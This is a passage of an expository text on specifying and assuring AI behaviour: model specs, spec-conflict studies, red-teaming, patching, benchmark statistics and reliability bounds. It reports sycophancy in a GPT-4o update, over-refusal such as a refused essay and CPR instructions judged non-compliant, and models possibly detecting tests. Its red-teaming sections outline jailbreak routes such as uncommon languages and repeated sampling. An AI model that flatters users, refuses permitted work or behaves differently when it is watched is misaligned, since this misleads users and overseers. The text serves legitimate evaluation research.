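Here U_i measures how well off person i is. To apply the definition, one needs this measure, a way to predict both outcomes, and a choice of default. People disagree about all three. Suppose a chatbot explains how to make a poison to a user who would otherwise have found the recipe elsewhere. The victim is no worse off than under the default, so the explanation is harmless under the definition. Refusing to help a sick person is harmful if the default is to answer, but not if the default is to stay silent. Many actions also help some people and hurt others, and the definition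 doesn't include a way to weigh these effects. For physical harm, one also needs a model of the system's surroundings.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a similar reason for not simply telling a model to "be helpful and safe". What that instruction means depends heavily on context and on value judgements that greater intelligence alone can't settle. The company adds that such a short rule would leave out specifics that people could debate, such as which content a model should refuse to provide.

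### Specifications in ordinary language

OpenAI's alternative is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Every rule has an authority level. Users and developers can't override the hard rules, most of which are prohibitions. The other rules are defaults. For example, a user can usually get joke insults despite a default against abuse, but no user can get help with a bomb. The document also has worked examples and lists of considerations for grey areas. OpenAI wants each rule to be concrete enough that one reader can write an answer to a realistic prompt and another can tell whether the answer complies. A rule this concrete is a specification, even though it contains no mathematics.

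The current version dates from 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) explains that the update clarified how models should treat false premises, added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removed outdated guidance for older models.

Anthropic rewrote its constitution for Claude in January 2026. The document contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create biological weapons. Otherwise it mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and relies on the model's judgement. This approach may help in situations that nobody foresaw, but it makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a particular answer breaks the specification.

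*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow documents of this kind. Its minimum standard was that a developer's model should follow that developer's document, as judged by the developer's own model. It tested 16 models on 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 20 prompts per statement. By this standard, Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These models are now old, and a judge from the same developer may share their blind spots.

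The study also found a badly written rule in the Model Spec, which told models to try to prevent imminent harm but to offer only generic advice and a disclaimer about their lack of expertise. The judges followed this wording and marked models as non-compliant when they gave instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). If a developer had trained a model on those verdicts, the model could have learned to withhold instructions that save lives.

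### What disagreement between models reveals

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such problems on a much larger scale. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The team also generated variants of each request in which the user leaned towards one value or the other. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and they kept about 300,000 that were sufficiently different from one another.

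Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement on a scenario x was the standard deviation of the twelve scores, for whichever of the two values gave the larger result:

> D(x) = max over v ∈ {v₁, v₂} of SD(r₁ᵛ, …, r₁₂ᵛ).

The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios, nearly a quarter of the total. But models from different developers may disagree because their developers want different things. To get evidence about a specification, Zhang and colleagues therefore examined five OpenAI models, which are all supposed to follow the Model Spec. Three judge models read the document and voted on whether each answer complied.

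| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models complied | Some complied, some failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
| Those with high disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 57.1% | 3.6% |
| Those with high disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

When five models give very different answers and the judges reject all of them, there may be no answer that complies. Zhang and colleagues read examples of these cases and found conflicts between rules. For instance, under the Model Spec, models were supposed to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid providing dangerous information. If a request had both a legitimate and a harmful use, a model could break a rule whether it answered or refused.

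The 17.9% in the bottom row reflects a different kind of weakness. Under the document, very different answers sometimes count as equally good. When users asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The room for such differences may be deliberate or a gap in the specification.

In most of the high-disagreement scenarios, however, some models complied and others failed. If the judges were right, the specification separated good answers from bad ones in those scenarios, but training had not made all the models follow it. Disagreement is therefore a good way to choose which scenarios to read, but a poor measure of how many defects a specification has.

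The judges were not very reliable either. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the result because everything in it was true, while another rejected it for what it left out. By majority vote, all five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement. If one judge's objection was enough, that figure rose to 49.4%. The text of the Model Spec evidently leaves a lot open to interpretation.

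Models can also agree when the specification is defective. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the rule that models should present any point of view on request, and they attribute it to a tension between that rule and the rules on accuracy. Comparing the models' answers would not have revealed this conflict, regardless of which rule should take priority.

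### Looking for contradictions in the text

A more direct method is to check the document itself, as Xie, Pawagi and colleagues did with the August 2026 Model Spec in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026). They point out that one can't infer a defect in the document from a model's behaviour alone, partly because outsiders don't know which version the model learned from.

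They turned the text into 405 rules, each with an authority level, a precondition P and a postcondition Q, much like the ACAS Xu properties but in English. They didn't translate the rules into logic because formal languages tend to lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must", along with many defaults and exceptions. The number of rules depends on who divides up the text. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) divided OpenAI's document into 197 testable tenets, and Ahmed and colleagues worked with 46 statements from an earlier version.

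Two rules of equal authority are inconsistent if there is a situation s in which both apply and no response satisfies both:

> There is an s such that P₁(s) and P₂(s) hold, but no response satisfies both Q₁(s) and Q₂(s).

Checking every pair of rules would have taken more than 80,000 comparisons, so the team grouped related rules into 32 sets. A language model then searched each set for conflicts five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five. Without these requirements, the same model reported 221 candidates, of which three were real. When it received the whole document in a single prompt, it reported 16 candidates, and none were real.

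In one confirmed conflict, a developer's program needs a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and nothing else. Under one rule, the model should return the translation without comment, but under another it should point out false premises. The August update had just clarified how to handle false premises. Another conflict arises because the Model Spec requires the model both to obey the law and to disclose what it leaves out, and a law could require an omission while forbidding the model to mention it.

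A third case is less convincing. A parent who has put a child at risk says, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery. But a model that declines to reassure her breaks neither rule, so the pair doesn't meet Xie and colleagues' definition of a conflict and is better described as unclear guidance. The method also gives no estimate of how many conflicts it missed, and because it checks only pairs, it can miss conflicts that arise only when three rules apply together. Even so, it found specific defects for about $11 each, and OpenAI has begun discussing them internally.

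### Checking that a specification is the right one

A specification can be consistent and still require the wrong behavior. The simplest form of validation is to have subject experts read it. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and people from research, product, safety, policy and legal teams have to approve the final text. A paramedic would probably have spotted the problem with the rule on imminent harm. Expert readers are less likely to notice a conflict between two sensible rules in different sections.

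Another method is to apply the specification to cases where people already know the answer. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its own tests, a set of 596 prompts about 225 clauses. Each prompt has a short rubric explaining what compliance means in that case. The team wrote sample answers, had people label them compliant or non-compliant, and checked whether a grader using the rubric gave the same labels. When it didn't, they investigated whether the mistake was in the rubric, the grader's reading or the human label.

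Guo and Wolfe write that the Model Spec should in theory be enough for grading, but that adding rubrics made the grading more accurate. This suggests that the text alone doesn't always settle a case. OpenAI's models complied with it on between 72% (GPT-4o) and 89% (GPT-5 Thinking) of the prompts. The tests give only a rough picture of compliance, because they use fewer than three prompts per clause and the prompts are ordinary requests rather than attempts to trick the model.

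The same idea works for formal specifications. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) presents a benchmark for specifications that AI systems write in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The benchmark checks whether each specification is valid Lean, how it compares with a reference specification, and whether it classifies labelled examples correctly. These checks are separate because a specification can be valid Lean and still describe the wrong behaviour.

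In mutation testing, engineers deliberately break a system and check whether the broken version, called a mutant, violates the specification. Suppose someone swaps the left and right outputs of an ACAS Xu network. The property about an intruder straight ahead still holds, because it concerns only "clear of conflict". The mutant would satisfy a specification with only that property, so the specification also needs a rule about direction. One of the ten properties supplies it by requiring a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. A mutant that satisfies the specification doesn't always reveal a gap, because some changes to a network make no difference that matters.

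Developers could test a behavioural document in the same way, for example by instructing a model to flatter its users and checking that its compliance score falls. OpenAI created a mutant of this kind by accident in April 2025. Ahmed and colleagues recount that an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the Model Spec. The tests that OpenAI used to approve the release didn't measure sycophancy.

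### How much narrow specifications can do

For many of the things people want from a chatbot, missing specifications are the main obstacle to constructive assurance, because nobody can prove that a system meets a requirement that nobody can write. For example, judges can't agree on whether an answer that leaves out important facts is accurate, and a better proof technique wouldn't settle the disagreement.

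Developers can rule out particular harms without defining harm in general. Rust's compiler, for example, prevents memory errors without a description of what the program is for. Equally precise rules can forbid an agent to delete files outside a given folder, spend more than a given amount, or send a password to an outside address. Such rules are easy to state when the harm is an action that ordinary software can observe, such as a payment or a file deletion, but hard to state when it depends on what a text means or what its reader will do with it. A rule against revealing a password through hints, for example, is harder to state than a rule against sending it in its original form.

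For agents that act through software, the lack of a general specification is a poor reason to put off constructive work. Developers could write many useful rules now, though it is harder to tell whether they can enforce those rules and how much useful work the rules would block. For the content of a model's answers, missing specifications remain a serious obstacle. Proof can also be difficult even when a specification exists. Local robustness, for example, has a one-line formula but is still hard to prove for large networks. Narrow rules also cover only the harms that someone thought to write down, so an agent could obey all three rules above and still send a customer the wrong medical advice.

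## Red-teaming, benchmarks and patching as evidence

AI developers also attack their own models to find the harms that written rules miss. They fix the weaknesses they find and attack again. Much of the evidence developers publish about a new model's safety comes from this cycle.

### Three ways to attack a model

Human red-teamers try to get a model to break its rules by questioning it. Some work for the developer, and others are outside specialists, such as virologists or security researchers. A specialist can follow up a promising answer and judge whether it would help a criminal, but specialists are scarce and work slowly.

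Automated attackers are programs, often language models, that write prompts, read the answers and vary the prompts that came closest to working. Another model usually judges which answers are harmful. These programs can try far more prompts than a person, but they count only the failures that the judging model detects.

The third method uses a fixed set of prompts, such as the 520 in AdvBench or the 400 in HarmBench. Developers give each model the same prompts and report how many produced a harmful answer. This makes it easy to test many models, but a fixed set doesn't adapt to each model's weaknesses.

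According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the best current red-teaming combines automated and manual attacks, and red-teaming is especially difficult when several AI agents interact. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that many campaigns are conducted privately. The public sees a brief summary with few details of the method, so outsiders can rarely repeat the test.

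### Repairing a model

Engineers have three main ways to repair a model after an attack succeeds. They can train it further on better answers to the prompts that caused the failure, add filters that check its inputs and outputs, or change the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation.

The software patch for Heartbleed blocked every message with a false length. Further training instead adjusts weights that the model uses for many purposes, making some answers more likely and others less likely. If it cuts the chance of a harmful answer to one prompt from 5% to 0.1%, an attacker who sends that prompt 1,000 times still has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

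The repair may also fail to cover prompts that mean the same thing but look different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes get around safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in the training data. Nobody can work out from a model's weights which prompts a round of training has covered, whereas a programmer can read a software patch and work out which inputs it affects.

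Training can disturb other behaviour too. The same report describes a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models, so the benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. A safety repair changes the weights in the same way, though this training was not one. Software patches can also have side effects, as CrowdStrike's update did, but programmers can usually trace them to a particular piece of code or data.

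Changing the system prompt is quick and doesn't change the weights, but the model may not follow the new instructions. A filter applies whether or not the model follows them, though attackers may be able to fool the filter too if it is itself a learned model.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. For over a decade, researchers have studied small changes to pictures that fool image classifiers, but they have made little progress on preventing such attacks. Sinha and colleagues compare these weaknesses to Spectre, an attack on processors that engineers contain with partial fixes and several layers of defence. They recommend recording each unpatchable weakness as a class and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability within it. Developers who block one attack would then be less likely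 to think they had removed the weakness.

### Google's four functions

Grzelak, Olive and Pande (2025), in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, describe how Google organises this work. They define security assurance as an effort across several teams to achieve high confidence that the company's controls enforce its security policies. It has four main functions:

- Threat intelligence analysts study who is attacking and which techniques they use.
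- Red teams imitate those attackers and also try attacks that nobody has used yet.
- Vulnerability management staff scan code, storage and training systems for known flaws.
- Detection and response staff watch for attacks that have got past the controls, contain them and investigate.

All four pass their findings to the engineers who make repairs. For example, an analyst might report a new technique, which the red team tries on Google's systems. If it works, vulnerability management builds an automatic test for the flaw, and detection staff learn what the attack looks like.

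This is a fair picture of mainstream practice, which is mostly reactive. Each function starts from a flaw or an attack that someone found or imagined, and none can show that a kind of failure is impossible. Grzelak and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A large model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a few good results are weaker evidence than they would be for ordinary code. Testing a sample of inputs also can't rule out bad behaviour on an input that an attacker has designed. They conclude that red-teaming is even more important for AI, but a red team also tests only a sample of inputs, however well chosen.

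The paper also recommends putting a filter with fixed rules around the model, for instance to check that a text contains only a safe subset of HTML, and testing the filter separately with ordinary unit tests. Engineers can also run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and services the agent can reach, regardless of what the model writes. Grzelak and colleagues regard these restrictions as the fundamental source of assurance for agents, and filtering the model's output as an additional layer.

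### What one failure proves

If a red team gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, that refutes the claim that the model never does so, however well it answers other prompts. Someone still has to confirm that the failure is real by reproducing it and checking that the instructions are correct.

Red-teaming is also good at finding failures that nobody foresaw. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use an "existence proof", because it produces examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is. Some of these examples reveal a gap in the specification. For instance, if a red team got an email agent to send a false bank account number to the right person, the developers would learn that a rule restricting recipients isn't enough.

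Getting an AI system to give a harmful answer doesn't show how much harm the answer would cause. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, red-team exercises typically end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show whether users could act on it or how much it adds to what they could find elsewhere.

### What a clean result proves

Now suppose that a model gives no harmful answers to any of AdvBench's 520 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much this result should change anyone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model answers a share p of such prompts harmfully, and under the second, only half that share. If the prompts are independent, the chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ under the first hypothesis and (1 − p/2)ⁿ under the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood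 ratio:

> Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by Λ gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 means it is strong evidence for the lower rate.

For 520 prompts and harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should now put the chance of the higher one at 44%. The same clean result is much more informative if the rates are 1% and 0.5%. Λ is then about 0.07, and 138 prompts would have been enough to halve the odds of the higher rate.

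The number of prompts required grows in inverse proportion to the harm rate. These are Kaur's figures for the number of clean answers needed:

| Odds of the higher rate fall to | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% | 0.001% against 0.0005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| A hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

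The right row depends on what is at stake. If a regulator starts with even odds that a model is safe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the bottom row applies.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can change the odds under a given budget. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur advises developers to look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is below this boundary, because nobody has good measurements of those rates. The boundary also depends on the assumed budget. A million prompts would lower it to about 1.4 in a million, but someone would have to write a million independent prompts and have the answers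 judged.

Kaur compares harmful-answer rates of 1% and 0.5%. A clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence for the lower rate as a run with one harmful answer does. Both runs support the lower rate, because one would expect about five harmful answers at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%.

If the chance of a false report is 1%, a reproduced failure raises the odds that a model can produce a particular harmful output by a factor of about 100. A clean result hardly changes those odds when such outputs are rare.

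### Attacks that tell safe models from unsafe ones

The same formula covers skilled red teams if one replaces the harm rates with two other probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that a whole red-team campaign gets a harmful answer from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it gets one from an acceptably safe model, which may still fail occasionally. If n independent campaigns all come back empty-handed, the likelihood ratio is

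> Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a single unsuccessful campaign gives a ratio of 0.11. Getting that much evidence from fixed prompts at harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 would take about 4,400 prompts. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, five unsuccessful campaigns together give a ratio of 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than the single campaign gave. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, an unsuccessful campaign is no evidence of safety, however good the attackers are at breaking unsafe models. These values are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real red teams.

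A high attack success rate therefore does not by itself make a method informative. Developers can estimate q₁ by running the campaign on a reference model that they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. q₀ is harder to estimate because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptably safe. Both estimates may also be misleading if the model under test detects that it is being tested.

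Kaur also warns against counting each prompt in a campaign as a separate trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial would require a different person to start from scratch.

### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites and named five of them: XSTest, StrongREJECT, HarmBench, AdvBench and SafetyBench. The largest of the eight has 2,100 prompts. A model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean result on each of seven suites. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the chance is at least 5% on all eight, and 59% on AdvBench.

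Comparing two models takes more prompts. If one model's harm rate is 1% and the other's is 0.5%, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the harm rates, so the audit assesses only the suites' size. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Good results on either are poor evidence that a model won't give harmful answers, however large the suite.

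These figures are probably too optimistic, because they are correct only if the prompts are independent, and many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts. If the families average 25 prompts and results within each family have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts provide only about as much evidence as 150 independent ones.

The prompts also have to resemble what the model will face after release. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This is expected, because the benchmark prompts are meant to imitate attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Defences that passed fixed tests have also often failed once attackers adapted to them.

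### When success rates can be compared

Developers also use attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that a repair has worked. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft give two conditions that together make such comparisons meaningful. The two rates must estimate comparable quantities, and the estimates must be accurate.

They found a clear breach of the first condition in a study that reported 89% success for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older attack. For the new attack, the study collected 392 answers per request and counted a success if the most promising answer was harmful. For the older attack, it collected one answer per request. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 attempts will succeed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the new attack is better.

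Chouldechova and colleagues then tried a much simpler approach on a smaller Llama 2 model. They submitted each plain request 50 times, using a setting that makes answers more varied, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 more elaborate attacks in an earlier study had reached 88%, though that study used a different judge. The success rate over many attempts is the right measure for an attacker who can keep trying, but the single-attempt rate matters more if the provider blocks an account after its first suspicious request.

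Errors by the judge can break the second condition. Suppose the true success rate is α, and the judge flags a share t of the harmful answers and a share f of the harmless ones. The reported rate will then be, on average,

> tα + f(1 − α).

If two models both give harmful answers to half the attacks, a judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly can still produce different reported rates for them. If the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, the reported rate is 60%. If it flags 76% and 16% for the second model, the reported rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Similarly, in practice, judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

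The prompts may not be harmful. One study used ten prompts to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them. They recommend that researchers define what counts as a success before testing, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

Even a carefully defined success rate may be hard to reproduce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research questioning whether red-teaming gives reliable results. Two teams could reach different conclusions about the same model, because the outcome can depend on the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and whether the model has access to tools. The report also cautions that finding no problems doesn't mean the risk is low, particularly if the team had limited access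 or resources.

### Whether guardrails can ever be complete

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, NIST scientist Vassilev (2025) argues that developers can never finish red-teaming and patching. Vassilev published the argument in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. NIST announced it as a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails, including filters, safety training and monitoring, can be universally robust against hostile prompts.

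The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no finite set of consistent rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. It begins by observing that a policy has infinitely many prompts to block, because one can always make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text. For a forbidden prompt x and a number n, consider the statement

> Every program that outputs x is longer than n.

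There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose a sound checker can verify a proof of the statement for at least one forbidden prompt x. A search program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs and output the first x whose proof passes the check. This program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so it is shorter than n if n is large enough. But it outputs x, which contradicts the statement the checker verified. Therefore, no sound checker can verify the statement for any forbidden prompt when n is large.

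Vassilev's conclusion that some hostile prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not about whether the prompt is dangerous or whether a filter would stop it, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about it. A system that accepts 100 approved questions and rejects everything else has infinitely many prompts to block, so the theorem applies to it, yet it blocks them all. Vassilev's second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length, but it relies on the same statement and has the same gap.

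A simpler argument for expecting guardrails to fail is that human language offers practically unlimited ways to hide a harmful purpose, as Vassilev points out in NIST's announcement. If the specification is as broad as "never give dangerous information", attackers will probably keep finding prompts that the developers missed.

Vassilev's practical advice is therefore sound, even though the theorem doesn't establish it. He recommends that red teams constantly search for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails against each one, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. It isn't clear that developers can achieve this, because automating the search for attacks makes it easier for both sides.

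None of this rules out guarantees for narrower specifications. Despite Gödel's theorem, one can prove that insertion sort works on every list. Suppose a specification says that web pages must not determine who receives an agent's email. Developers can enforce this by having ordinary software take the address from the user's instructions and lock it before the agent opens any page. If the software is correct and the agent has no other way to send email, no page can change the address, including pages that no red team has tried.

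## Statistical bounds on how often a system fails

Ordinary software can lock an email address, but it can't check whether a medical answer is right. For requirements that software can't check, developers can test a system on a random sample and calculate a confidence bound. This is a limit on the system's general failure rate, computed by a procedure that errs with at most a stated probability. Kaur's likelihood ratios compare two failure rates chosen beforehand, whereas a confidence bound doesn't require that choice.

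### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently from the source that will supply the real ones. The chance that none of them causes a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. After a run without failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts, it would be about 0.6%, if the prompts were independent and typical of real use.

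The 95% means that, whatever a system's true failure rate, the procedure sets the limit too low at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of being under its limit. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so testers need about 4,700 trials to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, compared with 3,000 trials with no failures.

If engineers retrain the system after a failure, they have a new system and the count starts again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. This is difficult for developers who retrain a language model every few weeks.

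### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, we count hours instead of trials, and the limit after t hours without failure is 3/t. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. The requirement formally excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify other risks. They calculate that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years at that rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, so the requirement is not absurdly strict.

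Supporting this claim by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. Running more copies in parallel shortens the test, but it can still take too long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce their first failure, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

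Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After t₀ clean hours, the observer's probability that the system will run for another t hours without failing is

> t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system therefore has even odds of running another 1,000 hours without one. An observer who already had a favourable opinion of the system can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the prior opinion. To conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the system has even odds of lasting a million hours, the observer must essentially have believed this before the test.

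Debugging is also too slow a way to reach very low failure rates. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later repairs remove faults that rarely caused failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

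Another idea is to combine several imperfect systems. If two filters each miss one attack in a thousand and their errors are independent, only one attack in a million will get past both. But experiments with separately written versions of the same program found that they failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some inputs are hard for any system to handle, and an attack that fools one filter is probably more likely than the average attack to fool the other.

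However, Butler and Finelli's estimate falls to 1.3 years if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at its most demanding safety level, but includes a warning that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

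A developer can fairly easily collect a million answers from a language model, but judging them is the bottleneck. Butler and Finelli already noted that checking an output can take much longer than producing it. If the judge overlooks one harmful answer in ten, the bound on the failure rate will be correspondingly too low.

### How far a self-driving car must drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same formula to cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least this safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

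This is the best case because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers, estimating their fatality rate to within 20% would require observing about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough for a claim about injuries.

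A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in about six weeks, but the public was supposed to use the test results to decide whether to allow such a fleet. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road.

### Conformal prediction

The bounds so far apply to a system as it stands. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, instead changes the output so that the error rate stays below a chosen level α. The system gives a set of answers, and the set is larger when the system is less sure. For a classifier that assigns probabilities to "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "signpost", the procedure is as follows:

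1. Set aside n labelled pictures that played no part in training.
2. Give each picture a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new picture, output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With nine pictures and α = 20%, suppose the sorted scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.44, 0.60 and 0.85. The threshold is the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.60, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.40. If the classifier gives a new picture 0.48 for "pedestrian", 0.42 for "cyclist" and 0.10 for "signpost", the output is {pedestrian, cyclist}.

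The set contains the correct label at least 80% of the time. When ranked with the other nine scores, the new picture's score for its correct label is equally likely to take any of the ten places, and the set leaves out that label only if the score lands in ninth or tenth place. The argument works even for a bad classifier, though a bad classifier will produce large sets. A set containing all three labels always includes the correct one but gives the car no information about which one it is.

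The argument requires the ten pictures to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived was equally likely. This is true of independent draws from a single source, but not if the first nine pictures were taken in summer and the tenth in winter.

The 80% is also an average, so it is not a guarantee for a particular group of pictures or an individual one. Suppose engineers choose 90% coverage and a tenth of the pictures are taken at night. The sets could include the correct label for 95% of the daytime pictures and only 45% of the night ones, and the average would still be 90%. Engineers can calibrate the two groups separately, but they have to identify the groups first and have enough pictures of each.

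The guarantee also averages over the possible choices of held-out pictures. With nine held-out pictures and a target of 80%, there is about a 7% chance that the resulting threshold covers fewer than 60% of new pictures. Larger held-out sets make this less likely.

Conformal prediction still needs samples as large as those in the previous sections. With nine pictures and α = 5%, step 3 requires the tenth-smallest score, but there are only nine scores, so the set has to include every label. For an error rate of one in a million, engineers need at least 999,999 held-out pictures to avoid this problem.

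### Controlling other errors

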